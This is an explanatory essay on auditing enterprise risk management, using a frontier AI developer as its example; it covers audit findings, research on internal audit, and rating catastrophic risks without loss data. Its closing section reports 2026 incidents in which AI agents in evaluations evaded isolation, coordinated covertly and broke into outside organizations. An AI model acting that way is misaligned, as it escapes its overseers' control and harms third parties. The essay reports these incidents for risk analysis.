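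She needs different evidence for the other two. To learn about reporting, she uses the 20 confidential interviews to ask each researcher to describe something that worries them, and then checks whether anybody reported it. She can also count reports by team. If the people who test the models for dangerous biology sent none all year, they may have had no concerns, but more likely they don't use the form. Interviews can't reveal a risk that nobody at the company has noticed, so the independent list needs outside specialists.

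### Writing up a finding

Auditors usually write a finding in five parts. The criteria are what should happen, the condition is what does happen, the cause explains the difference, the effect is the consequence, and the recommendation is how to fix it. Clark Schaefer, a consulting firm, notes that the 2024 standards now define several of these terms, including criteria, condition and root cause. The auditor's finding on new tools might read:

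| Part | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The risk policy requires managers to identify any risk of severe harm before starting the activity that creates it. COSO's Principle 15 also calls for managers to assess substantial changes. |
| Condition | On March 3 the company gave its largest model, already on sale, a web browser and the ability to run code. By September 10 nobody had repeated the safety tests or added a risk to the register. |
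| Cause | The policy requires a new assessment for each "new model" and does not mention changes to existing ones. The product team assumed that the safety group was monitoring such changes, but the safety group had no notice of this one. |
| Effect | For six months, executives kept the product on sale without knowing whether the tools had given it dangerous abilities. If they had, customers could have used them to harm the public. |
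| Recommendation | The head of safety should test the model with its tools within two weeks and report the results to the board. The head of risk should extend the policy to new tools, permissions and data access by October 31. |

Auditors get the cause wrong more often than any other part of a finding. If she had written "managers forgot", the natural recommendation would be to add the missing entry, and the next tool would be left out too. Because she traced the omission to the wording of the policy, the correction also covers future changes. In describing the effect, she claims no more than she knows. She has no evidence that the model is dangerous, and exaggerating would give managers something to argue about other than the finding.

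The testing deadline is short because the model is already on sale, and waiting until the end of the quarter would mean accepting an unknown risk for another few weeks. The board should make that decision knowingly. If managers disagree with the finding, the auditor records their reasons in the report beside her own.

### The conclusion and the report

The IIA's 2019 guide calls for a final report that includes the objectives, scope and results, along with any conclusions, recommendations and action plans. It goes to senior managers, the board and others whom they think appropriate. The hard part is the conclusion, since the auditor has good results from one test and bad results from another. Averaging them into "satisfactory" would mislead the board, so she gives separate conclusions:

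- In the year to August, staff considered reported risks as the policy requires. (Random sample of 59 from 2,400, no failures; 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.)
- The company did not identify all of its significant risks of severe harm. Three of the 25 on an independent list were missing without a recorded reason, and one of them concerns a product now on sale.
- The audit cannot show how many risks both the company and the auditors have missed.

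According to the IIA, large recommendations may be premature if managers regard risk management as pointless bureaucracy, and auditors may achieve more by working on the culture first. More generally, it advises matching recommendations to the company's current stage of maturity and the stage it wants to reach. This is good advice on whether to propose a new company-wide risk system, but it shouldn't delay a recommendation to run a missing safety test, whatever stage the company has chosen.

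### What practitioners say against the guide

Norman Marks, a former chief audit executive who writes about risk, reviewed the 2019 edition on the publisher First Reference's blog. He liked the idea of examining risks to the risk process itself. He mainly objected that the IIA considers only potential harm, when companies have to take risks to achieve anything. He cited British banks that stopped lending in 2008. An auditor following the guide would have rated them highly because their risks were well within their appetite, although they had almost no revenue and could not have continued that way.

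Marks would judge risk management by whether it helps people make informed decisions and gives the company an acceptable chance of meeting its objectives. He sees "some but little value" in checking that managers follow their policies and that the risk register is complete. He would rather find out whether executives believe risk management is essential to their success, and he cites a Deloitte survey in which fewer than 20% said it helped them set and carry out strategy.

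The charge that the IIA ignores opportunity is a little unfair. The IIA advertised the 2019 guide as covering "the positive side of risk", and its list of things that can go wrong includes missed opportunities. But most of the activities it suggests to auditors concern reports, limits and policies, so Marks has a point about emphasis. He also preferred the IIA's 2010 guide, which was based on ISO 31000. Auditors can no longer get that guide from the IIA because in October 2024 it removed all its guides from before 2017, according to its *Global Guidance* page.

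Marks's low opinion of checking the register is harder to accept at a frontier AI developer. A company that can recover from its omissions may reasonably care more about decisions than about lists, but looking for omissions is worth more where a single one could be disastrous. Executives' opinions are also weak evidence here, because they may be pleased with a process that has never delayed a release. Still, Marks is right that a complete register achieves nothing if the people deciding on a release never read it, and the work program's test of release papers addresses that concern.

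RISK-ACADEMY's *Is IIA secretly trying to kill risk management?*, a blog post from a training company, is much harsher. It equates stage 2 or 3 with having no risk management, and objects to ranking risks with a heat map when better methods exist. It argues that auditors who followed the guide would still not know whether risk management was effective. The company sells courses in the quantitative methods it favours, which is a reason for some caution. However, the IIA's own *Enhanced enterprise risk management and strategic decision making* cites a 2024 article by Fraser, Quail and Simkins that makes a similar complaint, listing too much emphasis on reporting and too little influence on decisions among seven common problems with ERM.

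The argument has continued since the second edition. RISK-ACADEMY's *How useful is the updated IIA guidance on auditing risk management?* recalls a worry from around 2009 that the IIA's staff and volunteer leaders did not understand risk management well enough.

RISK-ACADEMY's most useful objection is that most risk management in a company is not called risk management. Engineers run simulations, finance teams compare scenarios, and buyers score suppliers, often without any contact with the risk team. At an AI developer, the most important example is the safety group's model tests. An auditor who asked only for documents with "risk" in the title would miss the company's best evidence, including the chat about the test environment.

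## Evidence on whether internal audit improves risk management

Marks and RISK-ACADEMY argue mostly from experience, and so do the guide's defenders. Academic researchers have tried to measure what internal audit achieves, and most of their results favour it, but hardly any of these researchers have measured whether a company finds its risks.

### What researchers have studied

Nkansa, Barr-Pulliam and Walker (2025), in *From Compliance to Strategic Partnerships*, reviewed 77 studies of internal audit's role in ERM, published in 23 journals between 2004 and 2024. They say COSO's framework guides their review, but they sort the studies by the roles in a 2009 IIA position paper. Thirty-four studies concern assurance, 28 concern advice that auditors may give with safeguards, and 15 concern work that auditors should leave to managers. A few studies appear in more than one category, so the number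 of distinct studies is slightly below 77.

Only six of the studies rely purely on archival data, such as company accounts and court filings. About forty are surveys or experiments. Few companies let outsiders see their audit reports or budgets, so researchers usually have to ask auditors about their own work, and auditors who think well of themselves may rate both the work and its results highly.

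Nkansa and colleagues conclude that better internal audit seems to make risk management more effective. The results point in that direction, but some of the outcomes, such as weaknesses in tax reporting, reveal little about a company's largest risks. Nkansa and colleagues group the study that most directly tests whether an audit lowers risk under roles auditors should not take, because the study also covers companies that use internal audit to train future managers.

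### Does auditing a unit reduce its risk?

*Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) compared business units that had been audited with similar units of the same company that had not. The heads of the units rated the changes in risk and performance. In an invented example, the pump company's head of purchasing rates her department's risk at 7 out of 10 before an audit and 4 afterwards, while the head of the unaudited warehouse moves from 6 to 5. Risk fell by 3 points in purchasing and 1 in the warehouse, so the estimated effect of the audit is a reduction of 2 points. A recession or a new chief executive would affect both units, so neither would distort the result much.

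Managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk and a larger rise in performance. The study's design is good, but the outcomes are the managers' own opinions. Someone who has spent weeks answering auditors' questions and agreeing to changes has a reason to believe the changes worked.

For risk identification, the measure can even give the wrong result. If the auditor tells the head of purchasing that the only sensor supplier may close, she should rate her risk higher than before, at least until she finds a second supplier. An audit that uncovered a serious risk could therefore look worse than one that found nothing and reassured everybody.

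Carcello and colleagues also found larger reductions in risk at companies whose internal audit had undergone a quality assurance review, and at those that used internal audit as a management training ground, rotating future managers through the audit team. Nkansa and colleagues cite two studies that found drawbacks to training grounds. Christ and colleagues (2015) found that companies with them had lower financial reporting quality, though steady leadership and audit committee oversight could reduce the harm. In an experiment by Hoos and colleagues (2018), auditors in a training ground gave investment recommendations that matched what managers wanted.

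Both sets of results could be right. A 2018 survey of 355 chief audit executives suggests that senior managers are more likely to use recommendations from auditors whose department is a training ground for managers, so those auditors may get small problems fixed quickly. But an auditor who hopes to work for the head of purchasing next year may hesitate to report that the purchasing department's list of risks is incomplete.

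### Does better internal audit predict less misconduct?

In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, Ege (2013) counted credible allegations of intentional illegal acts by executives, such as fraud and bribery. He took these from US government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits, so the outcome did not depend on managers' opinions. The sample had 1,398 annual observations of 617 companies from 2000 to 2009. He scored internal audit quality using the IIA's confidential survey data on auditors' experience, certification and training, and on the function's size, reporting relationship with the audit committee, and use as a training ground.

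Misconduct occurred in 9.9% of firm-years. A company whose audit quality was one standard deviation above average (ahead of roughly five in six companies, if the scores follow a bell curve) was about 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a case, a difference of nearly a quarter of the base rate. The difference remained after Ege controlled for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. In the 2014 journal version, Ege also controlled for the quality of internal controls and got a similar result.

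One study that separated internal audit quality into competence and objectivity found that competence predicted less misconduct but objectivity did not. This is awkward for the IIA, which emphasizes independence, but it may only mean that survey answers about reporting lines are a poor measure of how freely an auditor speaks. Abbott and colleagues (2016) surveyed 227 chief audit executives and found that internal audit needed both competence and independence to monitor financial reporting effectively.

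The main weakness of Ege's study is that it could count only the misconduct that came to light. Misconduct is also an unusual type of harm, because executives who pay a bribe already know about it. An auditor who deters them makes the company safer but doesn't help it find a risk that nobody had noticed.

The evidence from financial reporting is more mixed. *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) found that companies with better internal audit did moderately less earnings management, which means adjusting the accounts to make profits look better or smoother. The first results of *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, a study of Malaysian companies, went the other way. Companies with better internal audit had more abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that a company's ordinary business does not explain.

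*The Real Effects of Internal Audit Function Quality* (Abbott, Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, 2022) partly answers Marks's complaint that auditors think only about harm. It found that companies with better internal audit came closer to investing the right amount, especially if they were complex or had many opportunities to invest. The result did not hold in every subsample.

### Why well-run companies complicate the results

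Studies of whether internal audit improves risk management face a selection problem, because good auditors are not assigned to companies at random. A careful board is likely to hire good auditors and also to avoid reckless acquisitions, so its company may suffer fewer losses even if the auditors have no effect.

Suppose 100 well-run companies each have a 5% chance of a major loss this year, and 100 badly run companies each have a 15% chance. Suppose also that internal audit has no effect on these chances, and that 80 of the well-run companies pay for strong audit but only 20 of the badly run ones do.

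| | Well-run companies | Badly run companies | Expected losses per 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong audit | 80 | 20 | 80 × 5% + 20 × 15% = 7 |
| Weak audit | 20 | 80 | 20 × 5% + 80 × 15% = 13 |

In this invented example, strong internal audit appears to cut losses almost in half but actually has no effect. Ege found a smaller gap than the one in this example.

Selection can also hide a benefit. In an earlier study of 217 companies, Carcello and colleagues (2005) found that audit budgets were larger at companies that carried more debt and could better afford monitoring. Debt makes a company riskier, so if riskier companies buy more audit, a simple comparison could make audit look less useful than it is. Ege also found that companies caught in misconduct later hired more experienced and better certified auditors, so misconduct can affect audit quality as well as be affected by it.

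A partial remedy is to compare each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of traits that don't change, such as a cautious culture. Ege, Seidel and colleagues (2022) used this method among others in *The influence of management's internal audit experience on earnings management*. They concluded that companies benefit from managers who once worked in internal audit, because such managers are less inclined to distort real business decisions to reach a profit target. The method can't separate the effects of things that change together, for example if a new chief executive hires better auditors and sells a risky division in the same year.

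Experiments can separate cause from correlation because they assign treatments at random. Boyle, DeZoort and Hermanson (2015) gave a case to 108 practising auditors, who rated control risk higher when they were writing an assurance report and reporting to the audit committee. This is decent evidence that reporting lines affect what auditors say about risk, though the case was hypothetical and the auditors' careers did not depend on their answers.

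A company could run a small trial. If the pump company's auditors can review 12 of its 60 units this year, they might choose nine based on risk, pick three at random from the middle of the ranking, and later compare those three with the mid-ranked units they didn't pick. At three units a year, the trial would take a long time to prove anything, but the company would learn more from it than from asking managers whether they found the audit useful.

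### Does stronger risk management predict smaller losses?

The best evidence on severe losses comes from banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies that together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From public filings, they built an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk management, based on factors such as whether an executive was in charge of risk across the whole company, how important that executive was, and how well the board oversaw risk.

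The main outcome was tail risk, measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the 5% of trading days when they did worst, about 12 days a year. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher returns during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year also predicted lower tail risk in the next.

Ellul and Yerramilli note that selection could bias the results in either direction. A bank with a cautious culture might take few risks and also build strong controls, which would make the controls look more effective than they are. A bank that plans to take large risks might build strong controls for that reason, which would hide their benefit.

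To find out which was more common, they looked at banks after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. Banks with high tail risk that year had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than the others did. This suggests that a lasting business culture shaped both the risks and the controls. The relationship between risk management and tail risk still held when they compared each bank with itself over time. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but acknowledged that cause and effect are very hard to separate here.

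Even if the effect is causal, it comes from the risk management function, which is in the second line. Internal audit may have contributed, because D'Onza, Sarens and DeSimone (2020) found that organizations with more mature risk management also tend to have more mature internal audit. That correlation also makes it hard for researchers to tell which of the two produced the benefit.

The index also doesn't separate finding a risk from resisting it. Before 2007, senior managers at some banks did not realize how much of their exposure to American subprime mortgages came through complex securities and off-balance-sheet vehicles. A strong chief risk officer might have found that exposure sooner, or might only have had enough authority to stop traders from adding to an exposure that everybody knew about.

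*The Impact of Bank's Internal Governance Mechanism on Operational Loss* (Erzurumlu and Avcı, 2021) examines internal audit, internal control and risk management at deposit banks in Turkey, using data from the banks' regulator. Operational losses come from errors, fraud and failed systems. Turkish law requires every bank to have all three units, so the study does not compare banks that chose to have auditors with banks that did not. The banks still chose how much to spend beyond the minimum.

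Banks with adequate staff in their audit, control and risk management units had smaller operational losses, while extra funding had little or no effect. The characteristics of the audit and control units mattered more than those of the risk management unit. This suggests that an audit function needs enough staff before it needs more funding, but the evidence comes from one country with one regulator. Recorded losses are also an imperfect measure, because a thorough audit team may uncover losses that a weaker team would miss.

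### Which results concern finding risks

A risk missing from the register would affect the outcomes in these studies late or not at all.

| Study | Outcome | When a missing risk would affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Carcello and colleagues | Managers' ratings of risk and performance | After the manager learned of the risk |
| Ege | Public allegations against executives | Only if the risk was executives' own misconduct |
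| Prawitt and colleagues | Signs of earnings management | Almost never |
| Abbott and colleagues | How well the company judges its investments | Only if it led to a bad investment |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Share price falls, bad loans, returns | After it caused losses or investors heard of it |
| Erzurumlu and Avcı | Operational losses | After it caused a loss |

Four studies that Nkansa and colleagues cite deal more directly with risk identification. Carpenter, Reimers and Fretwell (2011) found in an experiment that internal auditors who brainstormed in groups identified more good-quality fraud risks. Eulerich and colleagues (2023) found that auditors who used technology-based techniques identified more significant risk factors. These results help an audit function decide how to work, and they support having several people, instead of one, compile an independent list of risks. They don't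 show that internal audit improves the company's own list.

Coram, Ferguson and Moroney (2008) analyzed 324 organizations' responses to a fraud survey by the accounting firm KPMG and found that those with an internal audit function were more likely to detect and report fraud. But the survey can't show whether an organization that reported no fraud had none or hadn't looked for it.

Steinbart and colleagues (2018) found that companies whose internal auditors and information security teams had a good relationship reported more control weaknesses and detected more security incidents, including some before they did serious harm. The higher counts were a sign of success, whereas more losses in the Turkish study were a sign of failure. A company that judges its auditors by the number of incidents therefore needs to decide in advance whether a higher number is good or bad.

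None of the main findings listed in the review comes from a direct test of whether internal audit improves risk identification. Such a test would be simple to design. Researchers would collect companies' risk registers and, a few years later, count how many of the events that did serious damage had been listed. They could then compare companies whose auditors test risk identification with companies whose auditors don't. But companies guard their registers closely, and for events that happen once in a generation the wait would be very long.

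### How much attention auditors give to risk management

Surveys suggest that auditors have spent little time on risk management. Abbott, Parker and Peters (2010) asked 134 chief audit executives at Fortune 1000 companies how they divided their budgets, and assurance on risk management received one of the smallest shares. Companies with stronger audit committee oversight tended to spend a larger share on internal controls. Héroux and Fortin (2013) surveyed 130 experienced auditors about information technology and found only a partial shift from traditional accounting work towards strategy. Both surveys are more than ten years old, and auditors may now divide their work differently.

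More recent surveys mostly cover attitudes and coordination. The Internal Audit Foundation's *New Research Highlights Increased Synergy between Internal Audit and Risk Management* (2026) announces a joint report with Baker Tilly and the audit software business Wolters Kluwer TeamMate on how the two functions can work together without losing independence. All three organizations have an interest in auditors doing more of this work.

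Bank supervisors' assessments are less favorable than those of either group of professionals. According to Capital Brief's *Half of large US banks have risk issues, regulatory ratings show*, which relays a Bloomberg report, a US regulator confidentially rated operational risk management "insufficient" or "weak" at 11 of the 22 large banks it supervises. As Ege noted, banking is the only American industry in which regulators enforce the quality of internal audit. The ratings show that a company can have a supervised audit function and still manage its operational risks badly, though they don't show how those banks would have done with weaker auditors.

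### Documents and decisions

Critics of the COSO approach argue that it lets companies earn credit for paperwork. A register, a heat map or a signed policy is much easier to check than the quality of a conversation about risk. Sarens and De Beelde (2006) interviewed ten chief audit executives at large companies in Belgium. At the companies that also operated in the United States, auditors advising on risk management focused on transparency and documentation, largely because of American disclosure rules.

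Jemaa (2022) followed one company over several years as its internal auditors introduced enterprise risk management by mapping its risks. Managers did not use the maps in their action plans, and some business units didn't know the maps existed. An auditor who checked only whether the company had identified and recorded its risks could have given the company a passing assessment.

The board may not hear about such problems. In interviews by Roussy and Rodrigue (2018), chief audit executives and experienced auditors said that annual reports to the audit committee were written to make a good impression. Managers may also ignore auditors' warnings, so a company can have a warning on file and not act on it. Nuijten and colleagues (2019) studied this "deaf effect" among managers of large information systems projects.

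COSO's defenders can correctly reply that the framework never asked for any of this, and that a company that draws maps nobody reads has failed to apply it. But any failure could be explained away as poor application, and auditors need to know how companies usually apply COSO. Jemaa's single company is weak evidence on that question. COSO's own 2026 survey, which found that very few programmes were fully part of strategy decisions, is stronger evidence.

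The defenders have better arguments. In Jemaa's case, the internal audit department that introduced the paperwork also reported that the maps were inefficient and recommended improvements. Records also make later checks possible. Without the dated notes in the files, the auditor at the AI developer could not have told a risk that managers had considered and dropped from one that nobody had thought of.

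Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of the strength of banks' risk management from public filings, and it predicted which banks would do better in the financial crisis. It should not have done so if, as they considered possible, banks appointed risk managers without real power merely to satisfy their supervisors.

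## Assessing risks that have no loss history

Ellul and Yerramilli could test their index because banks lose money often and the losses appear in their accounts. Managers also use records of past losses to rate the risks in a register, and auditors use them to check the ratings. A frontier AI developer has to rate its most serious risks without such records.

### From a risk to a rating and a rank

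Under COSO's Principle 11, a company assesses how severe each risk is, and under Principle 12 it ranks the risks so it can choose responses. Journal of Accountancy's *Enterprise risk management for a changing world* lists both among the principles that may be especially useful to boards.

COSO has managers consider each risk in three states: inherent, target residual (what they aim to be left with) and actual residual (what they have now). The pump company's sensor entry shows why a risk register needs separate columns for the last two. Its residual score of 8 assumes an approved second supplier and six months of stock. If the supplier is still waiting for approval and the warehouse holds two months of sensors, a fairer score might be 16, and a board that reads 8 will think the work is finished. An auditor should ask whether the register shows target or actual residual risk.

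The term "inherent risk" is also ambiguous. In *Risk Assessment in Practice*, a guide that COSO commissioned for its 2004 framework, Curtis and Carey (2012) write that some companies use it to mean the risk if their present controls fail, while others mean the risk with those controls working, before any new ones are added. Two people at an AI developer could therefore give the same model very different inherent risk ratings if only one of them assumes its filters are working.

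On Curtis and Carey's sample scale, a likelihood rating of 5 means once every two years or more often, and a 1 means once every hundred years or less often. The worst consequence sets the impact rating, so a risk that would cause little financial loss but put the chief executive in prison gets a 5.

COSO adds five criteria for ranking, which are useful when likelihood is the weakest number in the register. The last two columns are illustrations.

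| Criterion | What managers ask | Sensor plant closes | Thieves copy a model and use it to build a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | Can the company adjust? | Yes, with another supplier | Hardly; it cannot recall the copy |
| Complexity | How tangled are the causes and effects? | One factory, one part | Thieves, buyers, laboratories, governments |
| Velocity | How quickly does the harm arrive? | Months, as stock runs down | Perhaps with no warning |
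| Persistence | How long does it last? | Until new parts arrive | As long as copies circulate |
| Recovery | Can the company get back within its tolerance? | Yes | Possibly, though the victims can't |

COSO describes a multinational transport company that, after the 2008 financial crisis, stopped relying on a yearly assessment of impact and likelihood and began rating impact and vulnerability instead. The company decided that a pandemic could cripple it and planned alternative routes. When the H1N1 flu spread in 2009, customers chose it over competitors because it could show them the plans. The company was partly lucky that the change helped it within a year, but it had prepared without first determining how likely a pandemic was.

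### How past losses check a rating

Loss records let an auditor test ratings as well as discuss them. Suppose 20 risks in the pump company's register have a likelihood of 3, which the company defines as a 20% to 40% chance each year. Over three years, those risks had 60 chances to occur. Even at 40% a year, that would produce about 24 events on average. The auditor finds 36 in insurance claims, warranty records and incident reports. Unless many of them had a single cause, that is far too many to attribute to chance, so managers have been rating likelihood too low.

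The auditor can also check impact ratings against past losses. If managers rate the impact of a product recall at $1 million to $5 million and the last two recalls cost $7 million and $9 million, they need to explain the rating.

A company with no loss history can sometimes estimate a risk from another company's losses. In an example from COSO, a technology company wanted to know what a battery recall would cost. Dell and Sony had paid $400 million in 2006 to recall 4.1 million laptop batteries, or about $98 each. The company had sold 5 million similar batteries, so it estimated a cost of $490 million. Its managers knew that one recall was weak evidence, but they considered it enough to justify hiring three people to work on product safety controls.

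Even a long record may need correcting. An electric utility in the same guidance had ten years of data on how often its plants were available. When its staff added forecasts of severe storms, they found the plants would probably do worse than the record suggested. Curtis and Carey want the reasons for any such adjustment documented. An auditor can read those reasons and check whether the adjustments nearly always make the risk look smaller.

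### What ten clean years prove

A manager at an AI developer might give catastrophe a likelihood of 1, the lowest score, because none of the developer's models has caused one in ten years of operation.

The calculation for the 59 clean reports works here too, with years in place of reports, if the years are independent. The highest annual chance of a catastrophe that still gives a clean decade a 5% chance is

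1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26, or about 26% a year.

Ten years without a loss rules out, at 95% confidence, only an annual chance above 26%. An event with a 26% annual chance happens about once in four years, which would be a 4 on Curtis and Carey's scale. The ten years are therefore consistent with every rating from 1 to 4.

| Years without an event | Highest annual chance still consistent with the record (95% confidence) |
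|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 26% is an upper limit, not an estimate, since the record would look the same if the true figure were close to zero.

Pooling companies' records gives a valid limit only if the companies all ran about the same risk every year. Five developers with four clean years each have 20 company-years between them, which lowers the limit to 14%, but their models have changed enormously in that time. If only last year's models resemble the ones on sale now, the developer has a single relevant year, and one clean year is consistent with almost any annual probability of loss.

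A clean record is evidence against high estimates. Suppose a director thinks the annual chance of a loss is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. Ten years without a loss would happen 35% of the time if the chance were 10%, and 99% of the time if it were 0.1%, so she should lower her belief in the 10% figure from 50% to about 26%. If she had instead thought 1% and 0.1% equally likely, her belief in the 1% figure should fall only to 48%. The difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a great deal to a board deciding on a release, but ten years without a loss provide almost no evidence about which is right.

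### Why a matrix ranks catastrophe below late deliveries

This problem affected the rule for sending risks to the executive committee, because a catastrophe scored 5 and late deliveries scored 12. An exception for risks with the top impact rating gets the catastrophe to the committee, but the list still wrongly ranks it below late deliveries.

This happens because the ratings are not quantities. Suppose late deliveries have a 10% chance each year of costing $5 million, and the catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of costing the company $10 billion. The expected losses are $500,000 and $50 million a year. The catastrophe is a hundred times worse on average, yet it gets less than half the score. Curtis and Carey warn that ratings are labels, unsuited to arithmetic, although they acknowledge that some companies multiply them for a preliminary ranking.

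The lowest likelihood rating, "Once in a hundred years or less", covers both an event expected once a century and one expected once in 100,000 years. A developer's chance of causing a catastrophe could fall from 0.5% to 0.05%, or rise from 0.05% to 0.5%, and the rating would stay at 1.

Curtis and Carey recommend ranking the risks, then reviewing the order by impact alone, speed of onset, and the gap between the current and desired levels of risk. They also describe companies that weight the matrix towards impact. A moderate but frequent risk (3 × 5) and an extreme but possible one (5 × 3) both score 15, but these companies rate the first high and the second very high. An auditor can check whether the second review changes the ranking. If managers have ranked 85 risks every quarter for two years and the second review has never moved one, they are probably skipping it.

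Luttenton and colleagues object to multiplying likelihood by impact even when the numbers are real. They argue that the product approximates the average loss, while many board decisions depend on the extreme outcomes and on how fast conditions can change. They are right about catastrophic risks, because a company that earns $500 million a year can easily bear an expected loss of $50 million but cannot bear the unlikely $10 billion loss included in that average.

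### Ranking when the loss stops at the company's value

When a company calculates expected loss for itself, the figure stops growing at the company's ruin, as impact scores do. Suppose an AI developer is worth $40 billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that one of its models helps somebody kill 100,000 people. Assume that investigators would always trace the attack and that it would destroy the company. Valuing each life at $10 million, the total harm is $1 trillion. (The figures are invented, and the table leaves out the smaller harm that the other three risks do to outsiders.)

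| Risk | Chance each year | Loss to the company | Expected loss to the company | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data centre opens late | 30% | $800 million | $240 million | $240 million |
| Largest customer leaves | 10% | $1.5 billion | $150 million | $150 million |
| Service fails for a week | 20% | $400 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Model helps kill 100,000 people | 0.1% | $40 billion | $40 million | $1 billion |

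If the assessment counts only the company's own losses, mass murder ranks last, at a sixth of the cost of a late data centre, but it ranks first by a wide margin once everyone's losses are included.

The ranking also determines what the company spends on safeguards. A safeguard that halves the chance of the attack and costs $100 million a year would reduce the company's expected loss by $20 million, so a finance director would reject it, even though it would reduce the total expected loss to everyone by $500 million.

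The value placed on a life hardly affects the ranking, since the attack would come first at any value above $2.4 million. The probability matters much more, because at 1 in 10,000 the attack would drop to third even with all the deaths counted. Nobody has the data to choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

The sample scale in COSO's 2018 guidance would lead managers to rate a risk by its harm to the company. It defines a catastrophic impact by lost earnings or share value, months of bad press, staff turnover, prosecution and the loss of important customers, and does not mention deaths. Curtis and Carey's older scale includes fatalities among "employees or third parties", but a handful of deaths and a hundred thousand deaths would both be rated 5.

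COSO describes human rights due diligence, which follows principles the United Nations endorsed in 2011, as an exception to its usual rule. Companies judge severity only from the position of the people they might harm. A mining company might have to rate the harm to a small indigenous group as severe even if it thinks the group has no chance of disrupting the mine. Severity also counts for slightly more than likelihood, so an unlikely but terrible event can rank near the top. Nothing prevents an AI developer from rating catastrophic risk the same way. It would need to write a second impact scale that continues past the company's bankruptcy, perhaps in multiples of ten deaths.

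### What can take the place of data

COSO quotes the reinsurer Swiss Re as saying that people need either a sound understanding of cause and effect or a detailed loss history to predict how often a loss with many causes will occur, and that they have neither for future risks. COSO accepts a qualitative assessment when a company cannot quantify a risk, and the IIA's chart of likelihood and impact is optional. Managers may therefore use evidence other than loss history, and auditors may accept it, though how much auditors can verify depends on the method.

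**Qualitative ratings.** COSO notes that ratings such as high, medium and low need little data and suit risks with a strong moral side, but are less precise and more open to bias. An auditor can check that the company defined these words before anyone used them, and that two teams rating the same risk separately reach similar answers. She can also check which way ratings move. Luttenton and colleagues describe leaders who don't want to be responsible for a high score and negotiate it down before the board sees it. Suppose 30 ratings changed between the first workshop and the board meeting, 26 of them fell, and the files contain new evidence for only nine of the 26. The auditor can report this pattern without knowing the right rating for any of the 30 risks, which remains a matter of judgement.

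A scenario describes how events could unfold and how they would affect the company. In one COSO example, a property company on a warm coast modelled its profits to 2050 under several levels of global warming. It concluded that doing nothing would threaten its survival, and it could act on that without deciding how likely each level was. For a single decision, Luttenton and colleagues suggest replacing the risk score with a base case and a bad case, a note on what would widen the range between them, and two signals that would prompt managers to reassess it.

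Detail makes a scenario auditable. In an example from Curtis and Carey, currency changes cut a company's sales volume by 15% and its prices by 20% for nine months, and recovery takes another nine. Each of these assumptions is specific enough to test. An AI developer's scenario for a stolen model might assume that staff notice within a day and cut off access within an hour. An auditor can ask for a rehearsal, and if cutting off access takes nine hours, the second assumption is false. She can't, however, verify that managers chose the scenarios that matter most.

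Curtis and Carey say that companies most often ask experts for probabilities when an event is unlikely and its impact would be high. COSO describes the Delphi method, which puts questions to a panel of experts over several rounds. The panel's members will have biases, and those COSO lists include specialists' tendency to overestimate how much they know and like-minded groups' tendency to reason badly together.

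How a company combines experts' estimates can matter more than the estimates themselves. Suppose seven of eight experts put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.01% and the eighth says 5%. The median is 0.01%, while the average is about 0.6%, more than sixty times higher. An auditor can't say who is right, but she can check that the company chose its method of combining estimates before it saw them, that each expert answered before hearing the others, and that the eighth expert's reasons went to the board along with the figure. It also matters who picked the panel and whether its members own shares in the company.

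An internal auditor can test a panel of experts on questions whose answers will become known. If the experts give 90% confidence ranges for the results of 20 safety tests on the next model, about 18 results should fall within them. If only 11 do, the panel is overconfident, and the board should be suspicious of its narrow range for catastrophe. Accurate forecasts of the safety tests would not show that the panel can forecast an event that has never occurred.

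Experts can also break the catastrophe into steps, which engineers draw as a fault tree. The estimates here are invented:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts each year to misuse the model for a mass attack | 0.5 | 5 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 5% | 50% |
| Share of those that succeed because of the model's help | 0.1% | 5% |

Multiplying the low figures gives one attack in 40,000 years, and multiplying the high ones gives one in eight years. That range is too wide for a board to use in setting a limit, but the breakdown shows where more work would help. The company can measure the middle step by paying people to attack its safeguards. If they get through no more than 10% of the time, the worst case falls to one attack in 40 years, provided that real attackers are no better than the hired ones. An auditor can verify the tests and the multiplication,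 and can object if managers reduce the range to a single number. She can't verify the estimates for the other two steps, because those depend on people outside the company.

Leading indicators are measurements that change before any harm occurs, such as the number of users who get past a safeguard or the number of test results that surprised the testers. Under COSO's 2017 framework, as quoted by Luttenton and colleagues, organizations look for "triggers that will prompt a reassessment of severity". An auditor can test such a trigger in the same way as the one for late sensor deliveries, and can also check that the count is complete. It takes judgement to decide whether an indicator has much to do with catastrophe, and a poorly chosen one could falsely reassure everyone for years.

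An auditor who verifies all of this can say that managers formed their estimate honestly and in the way they had promised, but not that the estimate is right. With loan defaults or product recalls, a bad method sooner or later produces figures that actual losses contradict. For catastrophic risk, careful and careless methods alike might go uncorrected for decades.

### The 2026 break-ins as evidence

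Frontier AI developers now have some incidents on record. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. On July 30, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

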